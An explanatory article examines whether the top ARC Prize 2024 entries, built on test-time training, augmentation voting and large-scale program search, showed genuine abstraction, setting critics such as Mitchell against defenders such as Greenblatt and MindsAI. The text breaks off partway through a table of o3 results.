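# Did the ARC Prize 2024 methods show genuine abstraction? The deep-learning skeptics' case and the evidence

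## The puzzles, the 2024 competition and the question it raised

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is a collection of 1,000 small visual puzzles that test whether a person or a machine can work out a rule from a few examples. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and it is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from harder successors. For years computer programs did badly on it. During ARC Prize 2024, a public contest, the best score on a hidden set of the puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. Researchers have argued since then about whether the programs behind that rise were genuinely abstracting or reached the right answers some other way.

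### What a task looks like

Each puzzle, or task, has a few demonstrations and usually one test input. A demonstration pairs an input grid of coloured cells with its correct output grid. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), an early study of how people solve the puzzles, used a very easy task as a warm-up. Its input has a red line and a cyan line. In the output, the red line extends horizontally, the cyan line extends vertically, and the place where they cross is yellow. The solver has to infer this rule from the demonstrations and then draw the output for the test input.

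Grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours, and a task has 3.3 demonstrations on average. The solver must construct the whole answer grid, including its height and width, and only an exact match counts. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input to account for ambiguous tasks and accidental mistakes, but the 2024 contest gave only two.

The 1,000 tasks fall into four sets. Anyone can download the 400 training tasks, which are easier, and the 400 public evaluation tasks. The organisers have never released the 100 tasks in the private evaluation set. In mid-2024 they set up another 100 as a semi-private set, for testing commercial models that run only on their owners' servers. The owners could in principle see these tasks, so the organisers keep the two hidden sets separate.

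### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet built the corpus around a definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor guide, on this view, because a developer can buy it with more training data or write the solution into the program by hand. *On the Measure of Intelligence* works the definition out in terms of the lengths of computer programs and then gives a schematic version, in which each task contributes to a system's intelligence the expected value of

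$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The terms are defined relative to the shortest program that solves the task at test time. Priors are the share of that program that the system contained before any training. Experience is the relevant new information that training supplied, relative to the program's length. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program still missing from the initial system and the best solution to the training situations combined. If the training solution already covers the test, the difficulty is zero and even a perfect score earns no credit.

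These quantities are impractical to calculate for a real system, so Chollet tried to control them through the design of the puzzles. Every task is unique, and neither the program nor its developer should have seen the test tasks before. Each task gives only a handful of demonstrations, to limit experience. To control priors, the tasks rely only on core knowledge, the basic notions that people have from birth or acquire early. They cover the division of the world into objects that persist and touch one another, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. Chollet also aimed for tasks that "do not lend themselves well to artificially generating new data".

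The weakness of this arrangement is that the published score measures only skill. It can indicate efficiency only as long as entrants have no good way to practise, and several 2024 teams practised on large numbers of artificially generated puzzles. Chollet had allowed for this kind of problem in the 2019 paper, where he called his own claims for the benchmark "highly speculative", warned of "unintelligent shortcuts", and proposed public competitions partly to find out whether such shortcuts exist.

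### How well people do

Writers cite two different human scores, which come from different sets of tasks. Johnson and colleagues gave 95 online workers tasks from a sample of 40 and found an average accuracy of 83.8% within three attempts. This is the source of the "about 84%" (sometimes 85%) often quoted as human performance. All 40 tasks came from the easier training set, and the sample excluded tasks with output grids larger than 15 by 15.

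*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) covered all 800 public tasks with 1,729 participants. On the public evaluation set, participants averaged 60.2% with two attempts and 64.2% with three. Some authors quote the first figure and some the second, but both come from this study and differ only in the number of attempts. The 2024 contest allowed two guesses per test input, so 60.2% is the better comparison.

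| Study | Tasks | Attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 training tasks | 3 | 83.8% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 training tasks | 2 | 72.6% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 training tasks | 3 | 76.2% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 public evaluation tasks | 1 | 47.8% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 public evaluation tasks | 2 | 60.2% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 public evaluation tasks | 3 | 64.2% |

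Individual results varied widely. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and about a sixth solved none. Only ten or so people saw each task, but for 98.8% of the tasks, at least one of them solved it. LeGris and colleagues caution that their averages describe how paid internet workers perform at a given rate of pay, not what people are able to do.

There is no comparable average for the private set, which decided the contest. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people tried the private set's tasks early on and scored 97% and 98%, but two scores are weak evidence of how a typical person would do.

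### The 2024 contest

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize in June 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with more than $1 million in prize money. This included a $600,000 grand prize for reaching 85% on the private set. Entries had to run on one GPU (the type of processor that most AI systems use) for at most 12 hours, without internet access, and winners had to publish their code. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that these limits did not cover the computing used to train a system beforehand.

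Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, connects the grand prize's 85% threshold to the 84% average human accuracy that Johnson and colleagues reported. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, she suspects that 84% is too high an estimate for the harder evaluation sets. The later figure of 60.2% for the public evaluation set supports her suspicion. The grand prize therefore required a much higher score than an average person achieves even on that set.

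Progress before the contest had been slow. The winner of the first Kaggle competition, in 2020, scored 20% on the private set, and the record was 33% when ARC Prize opened, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. When simply shown each task and given one attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%.

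According to the organisers' announcement, ARC Prize (2024), 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries. MindsAI scored highest, at 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it chose not to publish its code. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a later paper on the team's approach, gives its best 2024 result as 58%, but 55.5% is the official figure. The ARChitects won the $25,000 first prize with 53.5%. The next two teams scored 40% each, and the grand prize went unclaimed. MindsAI and the ARChitects both used language models that continued training on the demonstrations of each test task before answering it.

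A second leaderboard, without prizes, let entrants use commercial models and roughly a thousand times the computing budget. Its best entry during the contest reached 53.6% on the semi-private set. It surprised the organisers that more computing and stronger models gave no visible advantage.

### What the organisers conceded

In the same announcement, ARC Prize listed several defects of the benchmark, including that the private set has only 100 tasks. A score near 55% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects means little. A rise of 22.5 points on the same tasks is much larger than that error.

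Every major competition since 2020 had used those same 100 tasks, and the organisers had reported back about 10,000 scores on them. A team can learn a little about the hidden tasks each time it changes its program and sees its score change, and Chollet and colleagues regard the accumulated effect over thousands of submissions as a substantial risk. Part of the improvement may be adaptation to this one set, though nobody has measured how much.

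No entry in the 2020 competition scored above about 20%, but when the organisers pooled the results, they found that at least one team had solved 49% of the private tasks. Nearly all of those entries used brute-force program search, which tries long sequences of hand-written grid operations until one reproduces the demonstrations. A method that few people would call abstraction may therefore be enough to solve about half the set. This doesn't show that the 2024 programs worked the same way. But the tasks MindsAI solved in 2024 could include all of that 49%, so only about six or seven points of its 55.5% score must come from tasks that no 2020 entry solved.

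The organisers also suspected that the public evaluation set was easier than the private one. A program's score on the private set is therefore a poor match for a human average from the public set, but claims that the 2024 entries came within a few points of "human level" rely on that comparison.

### Three meanings of abstraction

Prominent skeptics, including Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, doubt that heavy training on puzzle variants and sampling many candidate answers amount to abstraction. Defenders of deep learning take the same gains as a sign that existing methods go further than the skeptics allowed. The ARChitects (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) argue in *Product of Experts with LLMs* that language models often have the latent capacities the puzzles require but need the right conditions to express them.

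The two sides often mean different abilities by "abstraction". In the plainest sense, a solver abstracts when it infers the rule of an unseen task from a few demonstrations and applies it correctly. Exact-match accuracy on hidden tasks is direct evidence of this, so the 2024 scores favour the programs, though reuse of the private set weakens that evidence. Accuracy on new tasks that nobody had tuned a program against would be better evidence. If accuracy fell steeply on new tasks that people find equally hard, that would be evidence against abstraction. Under Chollet's full definition, it also matters how much practice and computing each point of accuracy required.

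A second, more demanding sense is the ability to combine known operations in ways that never occurred in training, which researchers call compositional generalization. For example, a model that has learned to recolour shapes in some tasks and shift them to the right in others would need to solve a task that requires recolouring and then shifting, even though no training task combined the two. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, considers this the core of what the benchmark tests. But Chollet and colleagues say that most tasks in the first version of the puzzles need only a single high-level transformation, such as "objects fall down".

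A hidden test set cannot establish whether a method shows genuine abstraction, because a secret task may still closely resemble something in the training data. Outsiders also rarely know what data a commercial or pre-trained language model was trained on. Stronger evidence would come from a controlled experiment. The researcher trains a model from scratch on a known list of combinations of operations, then tests it on new combinations of the same operations. The researcher also removes any augmentation (extra training examples made by rotating, reflecting or recolouring old ones) that would add the test combinations to the training data.

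Mitchell is mostly concerned with a third sense, the use of humanlike concepts that carry over to new variants. A correct answer can be misleading evidence of this. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple task in which the output is the colour in the middle of the input. Programs usually receive the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a rule that picked out the least frequent digits, sorted them and returned the second smallest. The rule fits all the demonstrations and happens to give the right output on the test, but it doesn't use position at all, and a different choice of digits for the colours could break it. Beger and colleagues call such a rule unintended rather than incorrect, meaning that it fits the demonstrations without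 using the concept behind the puzzle.

To tell the two apart, a researcher can ask the solver to state its rule in words, or can test it on many variants of one concept. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) takes the second approach, with ten easy tasks for each of 16 concepts and three test inputs per task. For "sameness", one task is to keep only the objects with the same shape, another is to keep only the lines with the same orientation, and in a third the answer depends on whether the two halves of a grid are identical. A solver that handles nearly all the tasks for a concept probably has that concept, but it could solve a single task some other way. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell also asks for tests of the same concepts in domains other than coloured grids.

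Exact-match scores can also understate a model's ability to abstract. Beger and colleagues found cases in which a model stated the intended rule but then produced the wrong grid, and the usual scoring gives no credit for stating the rule.

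## How the 2024 entries worked and what each part added

A language model trained on ARC-style puzzles still fails most new ones if it answers each in a single pass with fixed weights. The 2024 teams raised their scores largely by using more computation on each test task. MindsAI, the ARChitects and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) briefly retrained their models on each task's demonstrations, which is called test-time training. They then combined the models' answers to rotated and reflected copies of the task. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs per task without changing its weights.

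Vision researchers introduced test-time training in 2020, and MindsAI pioneered its use on these puzzles. Franzen and colleagues credit MindsAI's Jack Cole with first suggesting it for ARC. An early version of the team's system won the 2023 ARCathon, a previous ARC contest. MindsAI kept its 2024 code private, so the MIT group's paper is the better source on how the technique works.

### Test-time training

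The MIT group used Meta's Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them on variants of the public training tasks before applying them to any test task. MindsAI, the ARChitects and the MIT group all trained on RE-ARC, a collection created by Michael Hodel, a member of MindsAI's 2024 team. Hodel had written a program for each of the 400 training tasks that generates new grids following the same rule.

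A new task comes with solved demonstrations and an unsolved test input. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) make training puzzles from the demonstrations by holding out each one in turn. If a task has demonstrations A, B and C, hiding the output of C leaves a puzzle with A and B as its demonstrations and C as its test, whose answer is known. Hiding the output of A or B gives two more puzzles. The two remaining demonstrations can come in either order, which makes six. Applying the eight rotations and reflections of a square (counting the one that changes nothing) makes 48, before any recolouring. The group actually lists about 20 transformations, including shifts and enlargements, and caps the training set at 250 examples per task.

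The transformed puzzles still make sense because each transformation applies to every grid in the puzzle. If the rule is "objects fall down", a quarter turn produces an equally consistent puzzle in which objects fall sideways.

The model then trains on these small puzzles by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{d}\left(\sum_{n=2}^{K}\ell(y_n\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n;\theta)+\ell(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_K,y_K,x_{\text{test}};\theta)\right)$$

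$d$ runs over the small puzzles, $K$ is the number of demonstrations in each, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct grid a low probability. With A, B and C as above, $K$ is 2, so the loss covers the second demonstration's output and the held-out output. The sum starts at $n=2$ because the rule can't be inferred from the first input alone.

Training changes only $\theta$, the weights of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, while most of the original model stays frozen. Each task gets its own adapter, and the model goes back to its original state before the next task.

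To answer the real test input, the adapted model predicts an output for several rotated or reflected versions of the task, with two orderings of the demonstrations for each. The program reverses the transformation on each prediction, then selects answers by voting in two rounds. The first round keeps up to three of the most frequent grids from each transformation. The second picks the two most frequent overall as the two permitted guesses. Predictions from a single version did rather poorly, but voting came close to an oracle that picks the right grid whenever any version has produced it.

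Akyürek and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on 80 public evaluation tasks. With test-time training, the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model solved 29 tasks (about 36%), up from 5 (about 6%). The other results make sense only if 29 is a count, although some versions of the paper print the rise as "5% → 29%". Without the transformations, the model solved 16 fewer tasks, which the paper reports as a 55% decrease, and 16 is 55% of 29.

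Training on isolated input-output pairs, instead of small puzzles with demonstrations, reduced the number of tasks solved by 11. Sharing one adapter across all tasks reduced it by 7, and dropping the loss on the demonstrations reduced it by 3.

On all 400 public evaluation tasks, test-time training raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%. (One passage of the paper gives the starting point as 39.3%, but the results table lists that figure for another group's model.)

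The other group, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), described its work in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained one model to output the answer grid directly (transduction) and another to write a Python program that produces it (induction, or program synthesis). The direct model scored 43% on the public evaluation set with test-time training, and the program-writing model scored 38%. Together they reached 56.75%, because they tended to solve different tasks. When the MIT group applied its own test-time training to the direct model, that model's score rose to 53%. Adding the program-writing model raised the score to 62.8%, or 61.9% in some versions of the paper.

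With better training, the two models also solved more of the same tasks. The direct model had solved 42.2% of the tasks that the program-writing model could solve, and now it solved 73.5%. So it could solve many of the tasks it had missed without writing an explicit program.

### The ARChitects' use of augmentation

The ARChitects also trained an adapter for each task, but they used augmented copies at every later stage too. Their model, the 8-billion-parameter NeMo-Minitron, had a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Standard tokenizers often merge neighbouring digits, so the team cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens to make each grid cell exactly one token.

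For each task, the system makes 16 versions by rotating, reflecting, recolouring and reordering, and searches each version for likely answers. The model produces a grid one cell at a time and gives each possible colour a probability. The probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its cells' colours. The search explores every branch but abandons one when its product falls below 0.09, a threshold set by the team. If blue has probability 0.1 in the first cell, and the most likely colour after it has 0.8, the product is 0.08, and the search drops every grid that begins with blue. Since the probabilities of all complete grids add up to at most 1, each version can yield no more than 11 candidates. In practice, the 16 versions together gave about nine distinct candidates per task.

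The same model then scores each candidate $s$ for the task $p$ under 16 fresh augmentations $\phi_j$:

$$\text{score}(s)=\prod_{j}\hat{P}(\phi_j(s)\mid\phi_j(p))$$

Franzen and colleagues call this a product of experts, with each view of the puzzle acting as one expert. Multiplying the ratings penalises an answer that rates well in only one view. With two views, for example, a candidate rated 0.6 in one and 0.1 in the other scores 0.06 and loses to a candidate rated 0.3 in both, which scores 0.09. Averaging would have favoured the first candidate, by 0.35 to 0.30.

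There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Let $P$ be the true distribution over answers, $\hat{P}_j$ the model's distribution in view $j$, and $\overline{P}$ the normalised geometric mean of the $m$ views, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product. Then

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,\overline{P})=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat{P}_j)+\log Z,\qquad Z=\sum_s\prod_{j=1}^{m}\hat{P}_j(s)^{1/m}\le 1$$

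KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Because $\log Z$ is never positive, the combined distribution is at least as close to the truth as the views are on average, and closer when the views disagree. The theorem does not guarantee that the top-ranked grid is correct. If all the views share a mistake, multiplying them won't remove it.

Each row of the ablation below adds one part to the system in the row above. The figures are two-guess accuracies on the public evaluation set.

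| System | Llama, 3 billion parameters | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + 16 augmented versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + product-of-experts scoring | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + threshold search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Test-time training comes first in this sequence and adds the most, 26 points for both models. Each gain depends partly on the order, because parts added later have fewer tasks left to solve.

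How candidates were chosen affected the score more than how many there were. With the 9% threshold, the candidates included the correct grid for 76% of tasks. Choosing among them with the product rule scored 71.6%, compared with 66.6% for averaging the views and 63.5% for using only the most confident view. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% produced about nine times as many candidates and raised the share of tasks with a correct candidate to 83.5%, but the score rose only to 71.8%.

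### Greenblatt's program search

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) uses the demonstrations to filter programs written by GPT-4o, without changing the model's weights. Greenblatt gave the model each task as an image and as several kinds of text, including lists of connected shapes and of the cells that differ between input and output. The prompt, about 30,000 tokens long, also contained handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 Python programs per task, and the system ran each one on the demonstrations.

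For most tasks, the system then picked the 12 programs whose outputs came closest to the correct grids. It showed GPT-4o what each program had produced and asked for corrections, about 3,000 in all. Finally, it ran the test input through the programs that reproduced every demonstration and used the most common outputs as its guesses.

This solved 50% of 100 public evaluation tasks with three guesses, and 48% with two. Before the correction step, the figure was 37%. Doubling the number of programs added only about three percentage points, and Greenblatt extrapolated that his best prompt would have needed around 100,000 programs per task to reach 50% without corrections. With 1,024 programs per task, his earliest prompt scored 25% and his best scored 30%.

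In Li and colleagues' program-writing system, about 9% of the programs that fit all the demonstrations gave the wrong output on the test. For about half of the tasks where this happened, most of the fitting programs still gave the right answer, so a majority vote would correct the error.

### What the ablations can and cannot settle

Test-time training gave the largest gain in the MIT and ARChitects experiments, and MindsAI found the same on the private set. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* reports that its fully trained base model scored 5% when it answered directly, 13% with augmentation and voting, and 39% when test-time training was added as well. Li and colleagues' direct model scored 29.1% on the public evaluation set with neither test-time training nor reranking of answers across augmented views, 35.3% with only reranking, 39.3% with only test-time training, and 43% with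 both. The two gains overlap somewhat, since they add up to 16 points separately but gave 14 together.

The organisers reported that no static transduction system, meaning one whose weights stay fixed, had scored above 11%, but some published results are higher. Li and colleagues scored 18% on the private set with a direct model and no test-time training, and a larger MindsAI model also reached 18% with augmentation and voting alone. Both scores are far below those of the two leading contest entries, so the organisers were right that test-time training was important in 2024. High scores no longer require it. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists 93% on the semi-private set for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a general-purpose commercial model.

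Test-time training also depended on earlier training on ARC puzzles. MindsAI's larger model, which was trained on only about a tenth of the puzzle data, scored higher than the base model when answering directly (10% against 5%) but lower after test-time training (26% against 39%). The two-hour limit on these runs may explain part of that shortfall, since a larger model takes longer to train. Still, the MindsAI paper calls substantial training on ARC puzzles "indispensable" and argues that it teaches general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a hypothesis against every example, rather than memorised solutions. Under Chollet's definition, this training counts as experience and lowers the credit for a given score.

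An ablation shows how much a part raises the score, but often not why. The MIT model, for example, lost 16 tasks without transformations. In the example with three demonstrations, removing the transformations cuts the training set from 48 puzzles to 6, so the model may simply have had too little data. Or it may have needed the transformations to learn that a rule should survive rotation and recolouring. The experiment does not separate these explanations. If the second is right, people supplied part of the abstraction when they decided which changes leave a puzzle's rule intact.

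An ablation on exact-match scores also cannot show whether the model learned the intended concept. Scoring a candidate from many views rules out some shortcuts. The digit-sorting rule that Claude Sonnet 4 produced would give different answers under different recolourings, so agreement across views would expose it. But if the intended rule is "keep the largest object" and the model instead keeps the most common colour, it gives the same answer however the grids are turned or recoloured, and checking for agreement would not catch the error. Franzen and colleagues ran their system on ConceptARC, a benchmark that groups tasks by concept, and scored 73.3% with unchanged settings. This is good evidence that the method works on other puzzles of similar difficulty. However, they give only the overall figure, which does not show whether the system handled any one concept reliably.

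### Public scores against hidden ones

Most of the ablations above use the public evaluation set, where several systems scored much higher than on the hidden sets. The comparison below adds Jeremy Berman's entry, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and repeatedly revised up to 500 programs per task. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that this entry topped the secondary leaderboard, and also describes the joint entry by the MIT group and Li's team.

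| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and Li teams, joint system | 62.8% | 47.5% | |
| ARChitects | 71.6% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | |
| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | |
| Li and colleagues, reduced version | 36.5% | | 19% |

Greenblatt's 42% is lower than the 48% he reported on 100 public tasks. He had planned to submit a version with fewer samples, which may explain the difference. The ARChitects' row may also combine details from different versions of their system. The version that scored 71.6% trained only on RE-ARC, but Li and colleagues write that the contest entry benefited from their synthetic puzzles.

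Given the standard error of about five points on a hidden score, chance alone is unlikely to produce drops of 15 points or more.

Overfitting is one possible explanation, because developers choose settings that work on the public tasks and some of those settings may not work on other tasks. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since they tuned their system on 80 of the public tasks. They add that Llama may have seen the public tasks during pretraining. The ARChitects' choice of search threshold cannot explain much, because their system scored between 70% and 72% at every threshold they tried, but other design choices could have had a larger effect.

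The hidden tasks may also be harder, as the organisers suspected of the private set. A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted Chollet as saying that he had created the private tasks last and that they were "more unique and more diverse" than the public ones. Results from the reduced system of Li and colleagues support this explanation. The system used no test-time training, but its score still fell by almost half on the private set, and the score of its program-writing component fell from 14% to 4%.

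Unequal difficulty explains the semi-private results less well. If those tasks were much harder for everyone, Greenblatt's and Berman's scores should also have dropped sharply, but Greenblatt's rose by a point and Berman's fell by five. The two systems that lost about 15 points had both trained their own models on puzzle variants, while Greenblatt and Berman only prompted commercial models. This suggests that the trained systems were fitted more closely to the public tasks or to similar puzzles, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only four systems and 100 tasks.

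Later results don't settle the question. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the next contest, states that the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, evened out the distribution of task difficulty. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set, although its developers tuned the system on the public tasks. This three-point gap fits the view that unequal difficulty caused the larger gaps of 2024. But like Greenblatt's and Berman's systems, this one relies on general-purpose commercial models, so its results provide little evidence about models trained on puzzle variants.

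Whichever explanation is right, the public scores are a poor basis for claims about human-level performance. Akyürek and colleagues and Franzen and colleagues both compare their public results with the human average of 60.2%. The people and the systems attempted the same tasks, but only the developers could prepare for them, by adjusting their systems. The hidden scores, roughly 47% to 56% for the strongest systems, are better estimates of how often the 2024 methods solved tasks that were new to them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that only 13 of the 66 papers it surveyed reported both public and private results.

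## What the critics argued and how defenders of deep learning replied

Mitchell accepts that the 2024 entries solved about half of a hidden set of puzzles, but she objects to how they did it. She made this objection in two posts, one during the contest, when MindsAI led with 43%, and one in December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored far higher than any contest entry. Marcus made his criticism the same week as her second post, but he was criticizing o3, not the contest entries.

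### Mitchell's three assumptions

In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell lists three assumptions from Chollet's 2019 paper that had made the benchmark attractive to her. A solver should need little or no training on such puzzles beyond core knowledge, work out each rule from a few demonstrations, and not use much computation on a new task.

The winning methods broke all three. Teams trained their models on large collections of generated puzzles, then multiplied each test task's demonstrations and trained on those too. Both steps, and generating many candidate answers, used a lot of computation. Mitchell was surprised that this worked so well and "a bit disappointed". She suggested calling the outcome "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. As she summarises it, Sutton held that the best route to general AI is large amounts of data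 and computation, without built-in knowledge or structure.

Training on a huge number of similar puzzles weakens the scores most as evidence of abstraction, because the training data may have included something close to the test task. Multiplying the demonstrations is less serious, because the rotated and recoloured copies contain no new examples of the rule. Heavy computation makes a system less efficient, but a slow and expensive process could still involve abstraction.

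Mitchell had given a reason to doubt that last point in her earlier post, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. Chess computers get much of their strength from searching through enormous numbers of moves. Good human players search far less, because they understand the kind of position they face and plan accordingly. "The better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do," she wrote. Greenblatt's system needed thousands of programs per puzzle, and it wasn't clear to her that it did any abstraction at all.

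She had similar doubts about MindsAI, whose rise from 34% to 43% she attributed largely to more computation. The team had not yet published its method, and she mistakenly understood from interviews that its model wrote programs. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI explain in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* that their model outputs the answer grid directly, and that generating code did worse in their first trials. Because MindsAI did not sift through thousands of programs, the chess comparison applies less well to its system than to Greenblatt's, but her objection to training on similar puzzles applies better.

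In both posts, Mitchell also warned of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Because a large prize depended on 100 fixed tasks, teams could find ways to raise their scores that had little to do with abstraction. Her example was a neural network that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. The network played very well, but did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned to react to particular arrangements of pixels, without any concept of a paddle. In the first post, Mitchell proposed changing the private tasks continually. In the second, she asked for a larger private set and stricter limits on computation, or at least separate categories for different amounts of it.

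She had written on Bluesky that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose, referring to the 1,024 attempts that o3 made at each task in its more expensive setting. In the December post, she conceded that the term was wrong, because a trained model generates each attempt in an "intelligent" way. She preferred "heuristic search" but still objected to the amount of computation.

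### Does a guided search need some grasp of the puzzle?

Greenblatt had made much the same point about guided search in June. He began his project after Buck Shlegeris, a colleague at Redwood Research, said that language models could surely beat the existing record. Shlegeris then announced on X that they had, but as Mitchell points out, he was comparing a score on the public evaluation set with a record on the private one. A commenter on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* noted that the previous record holder had already scored 52% on the public set, and Greenblatt corrected his post. Someone, apparently Shlegeris, later argued that Greenblatt's result on the semi-private set at least answered the worry that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles in training.

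Greenblatt's main argument does not depend on the record. Chollet had said that a language model is frozen while in use and learns nothing from the task in front of it. Greenblatt replied that anyone who accepts his result has to give up one of three claims:

1. Scoring around 50% on these puzzles requires at least a little learning on each one.
2. Picking the best of about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
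3. Language models never learn while they are running.

Greenblatt accepts the first two and rejects the third. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must have got close to the right program by learning from the demonstrations in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. He adds that this learning is much weaker than a person's, since otherwise he would not have needed thousands of samples.

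This is a good answer to the charge of brute force but a less convincing case for abstraction, because a critic can reject the first claim. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that if the model already had the necessary abstraction from its earlier training, it had learned nothing from the puzzle. Greenblatt has some doubts about the first claim himself, allowing that a system might do well without any interesting learning if it searched through hand-written operations or had trained on "a huge array of very similar problems". He reasonably says that these concerns apply much less to his own method. But MindsAI and the ARChitects did train on large numbers of similar puzzles, so his argument does little to defend the two highest-scoring entries.

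Another reader of the Redwood Research blog said he would be more impressed if the model needed fewer than 500 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt answered that 128 samples gave 26% on the public evaluation set, about what his first prompt had achieved with 1,024. An updated version reached 36% with about 256. By Mitchell's chess standard, getting about the same score with an eighth of the samples is a step towards abstraction. But Greenblatt also estimated that his method would need around two million samples per puzzle to reach 70%, which supports her view.

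It is also debatable whose abstraction the better prompts reflect. Several readers thought that Greenblatt had done the real problem-solving. He replied that he and GPT-4o each deserved some of the credit, and compared his work to teaching a child or helping a blind person to see the puzzle. The comparison with sight fits the text descriptions of the grids, since GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours in images larger than 12 by 12 cells. It fits less well with his use of different prompts depending on whether a task changed the size of the grid, because a person had sorted the puzzles for the model. Greenblatt acknowledges that sorting the puzzles into many more categories would somewhat defeat the point of the benchmark.

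### People also bring prior learning

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether training should count against a model. He pointed out that nobody learns mathematics from the axioms of set theory. Children drill algebra and geometry for years, and if they can then solve new problems, we say they have learned algebra rather than memorised it.

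Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memory, but he defined intelligence as the ability to build a new solution out of known pieces when no stored solution fits. He contrasted Cole's model, which had trained on millions of generated puzzles, with a five-year-old who has never seen an IQ test and "could definitely do over 50%". He gave no data for this figure, and it looks doubtful for the harder tasks, since adults in the study by LeGris and colleagues averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation set, even with three attempts.

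Patel's reply works better for GPT-4o, whose general training on text and images is a bit like an education, than for systems trained on an enormous number of artificial grid puzzles. Training on such puzzles is more like rehearsing for one particular exam, and the people in the human studies had done nothing similar.

Cole and Osman defend their training differently in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. They argue that in deep learning, the network forms abstractions together with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. This combination has produced useful abstractions in vision and language, but the optimiser normally stops before testing begins. They propose keeping it running on each new puzzle, which is called test-time training. In one task they describe, the answer is the colour of the only line that doesn't cross any other. A solver might first decide that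 the thinnest line matters, because that fits the first few examples, and then overlook the evidence for the real rule. Test-time training reveals where the first rule fails, so that the model can find another.

This would answer Chollet's complaint about frozen models, and in June he told Patel that Cole's test-time training was working "extremely well". It would not help if the thinnest line happened to give the right answer in every demonstration, because no demonstration would then expose the model's mistake. The large gains from test-time training are consistent with Cole and Osman's explanation, but also with a model merely adjusting a familiar pattern to fit the new puzzle.

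### o3 and the dispute over its training

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024. Like its predecessor o1, it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It also made several separate attempts at each task, and Mitchell understood that it then gave the most common answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings:

| Attempts per task | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
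|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

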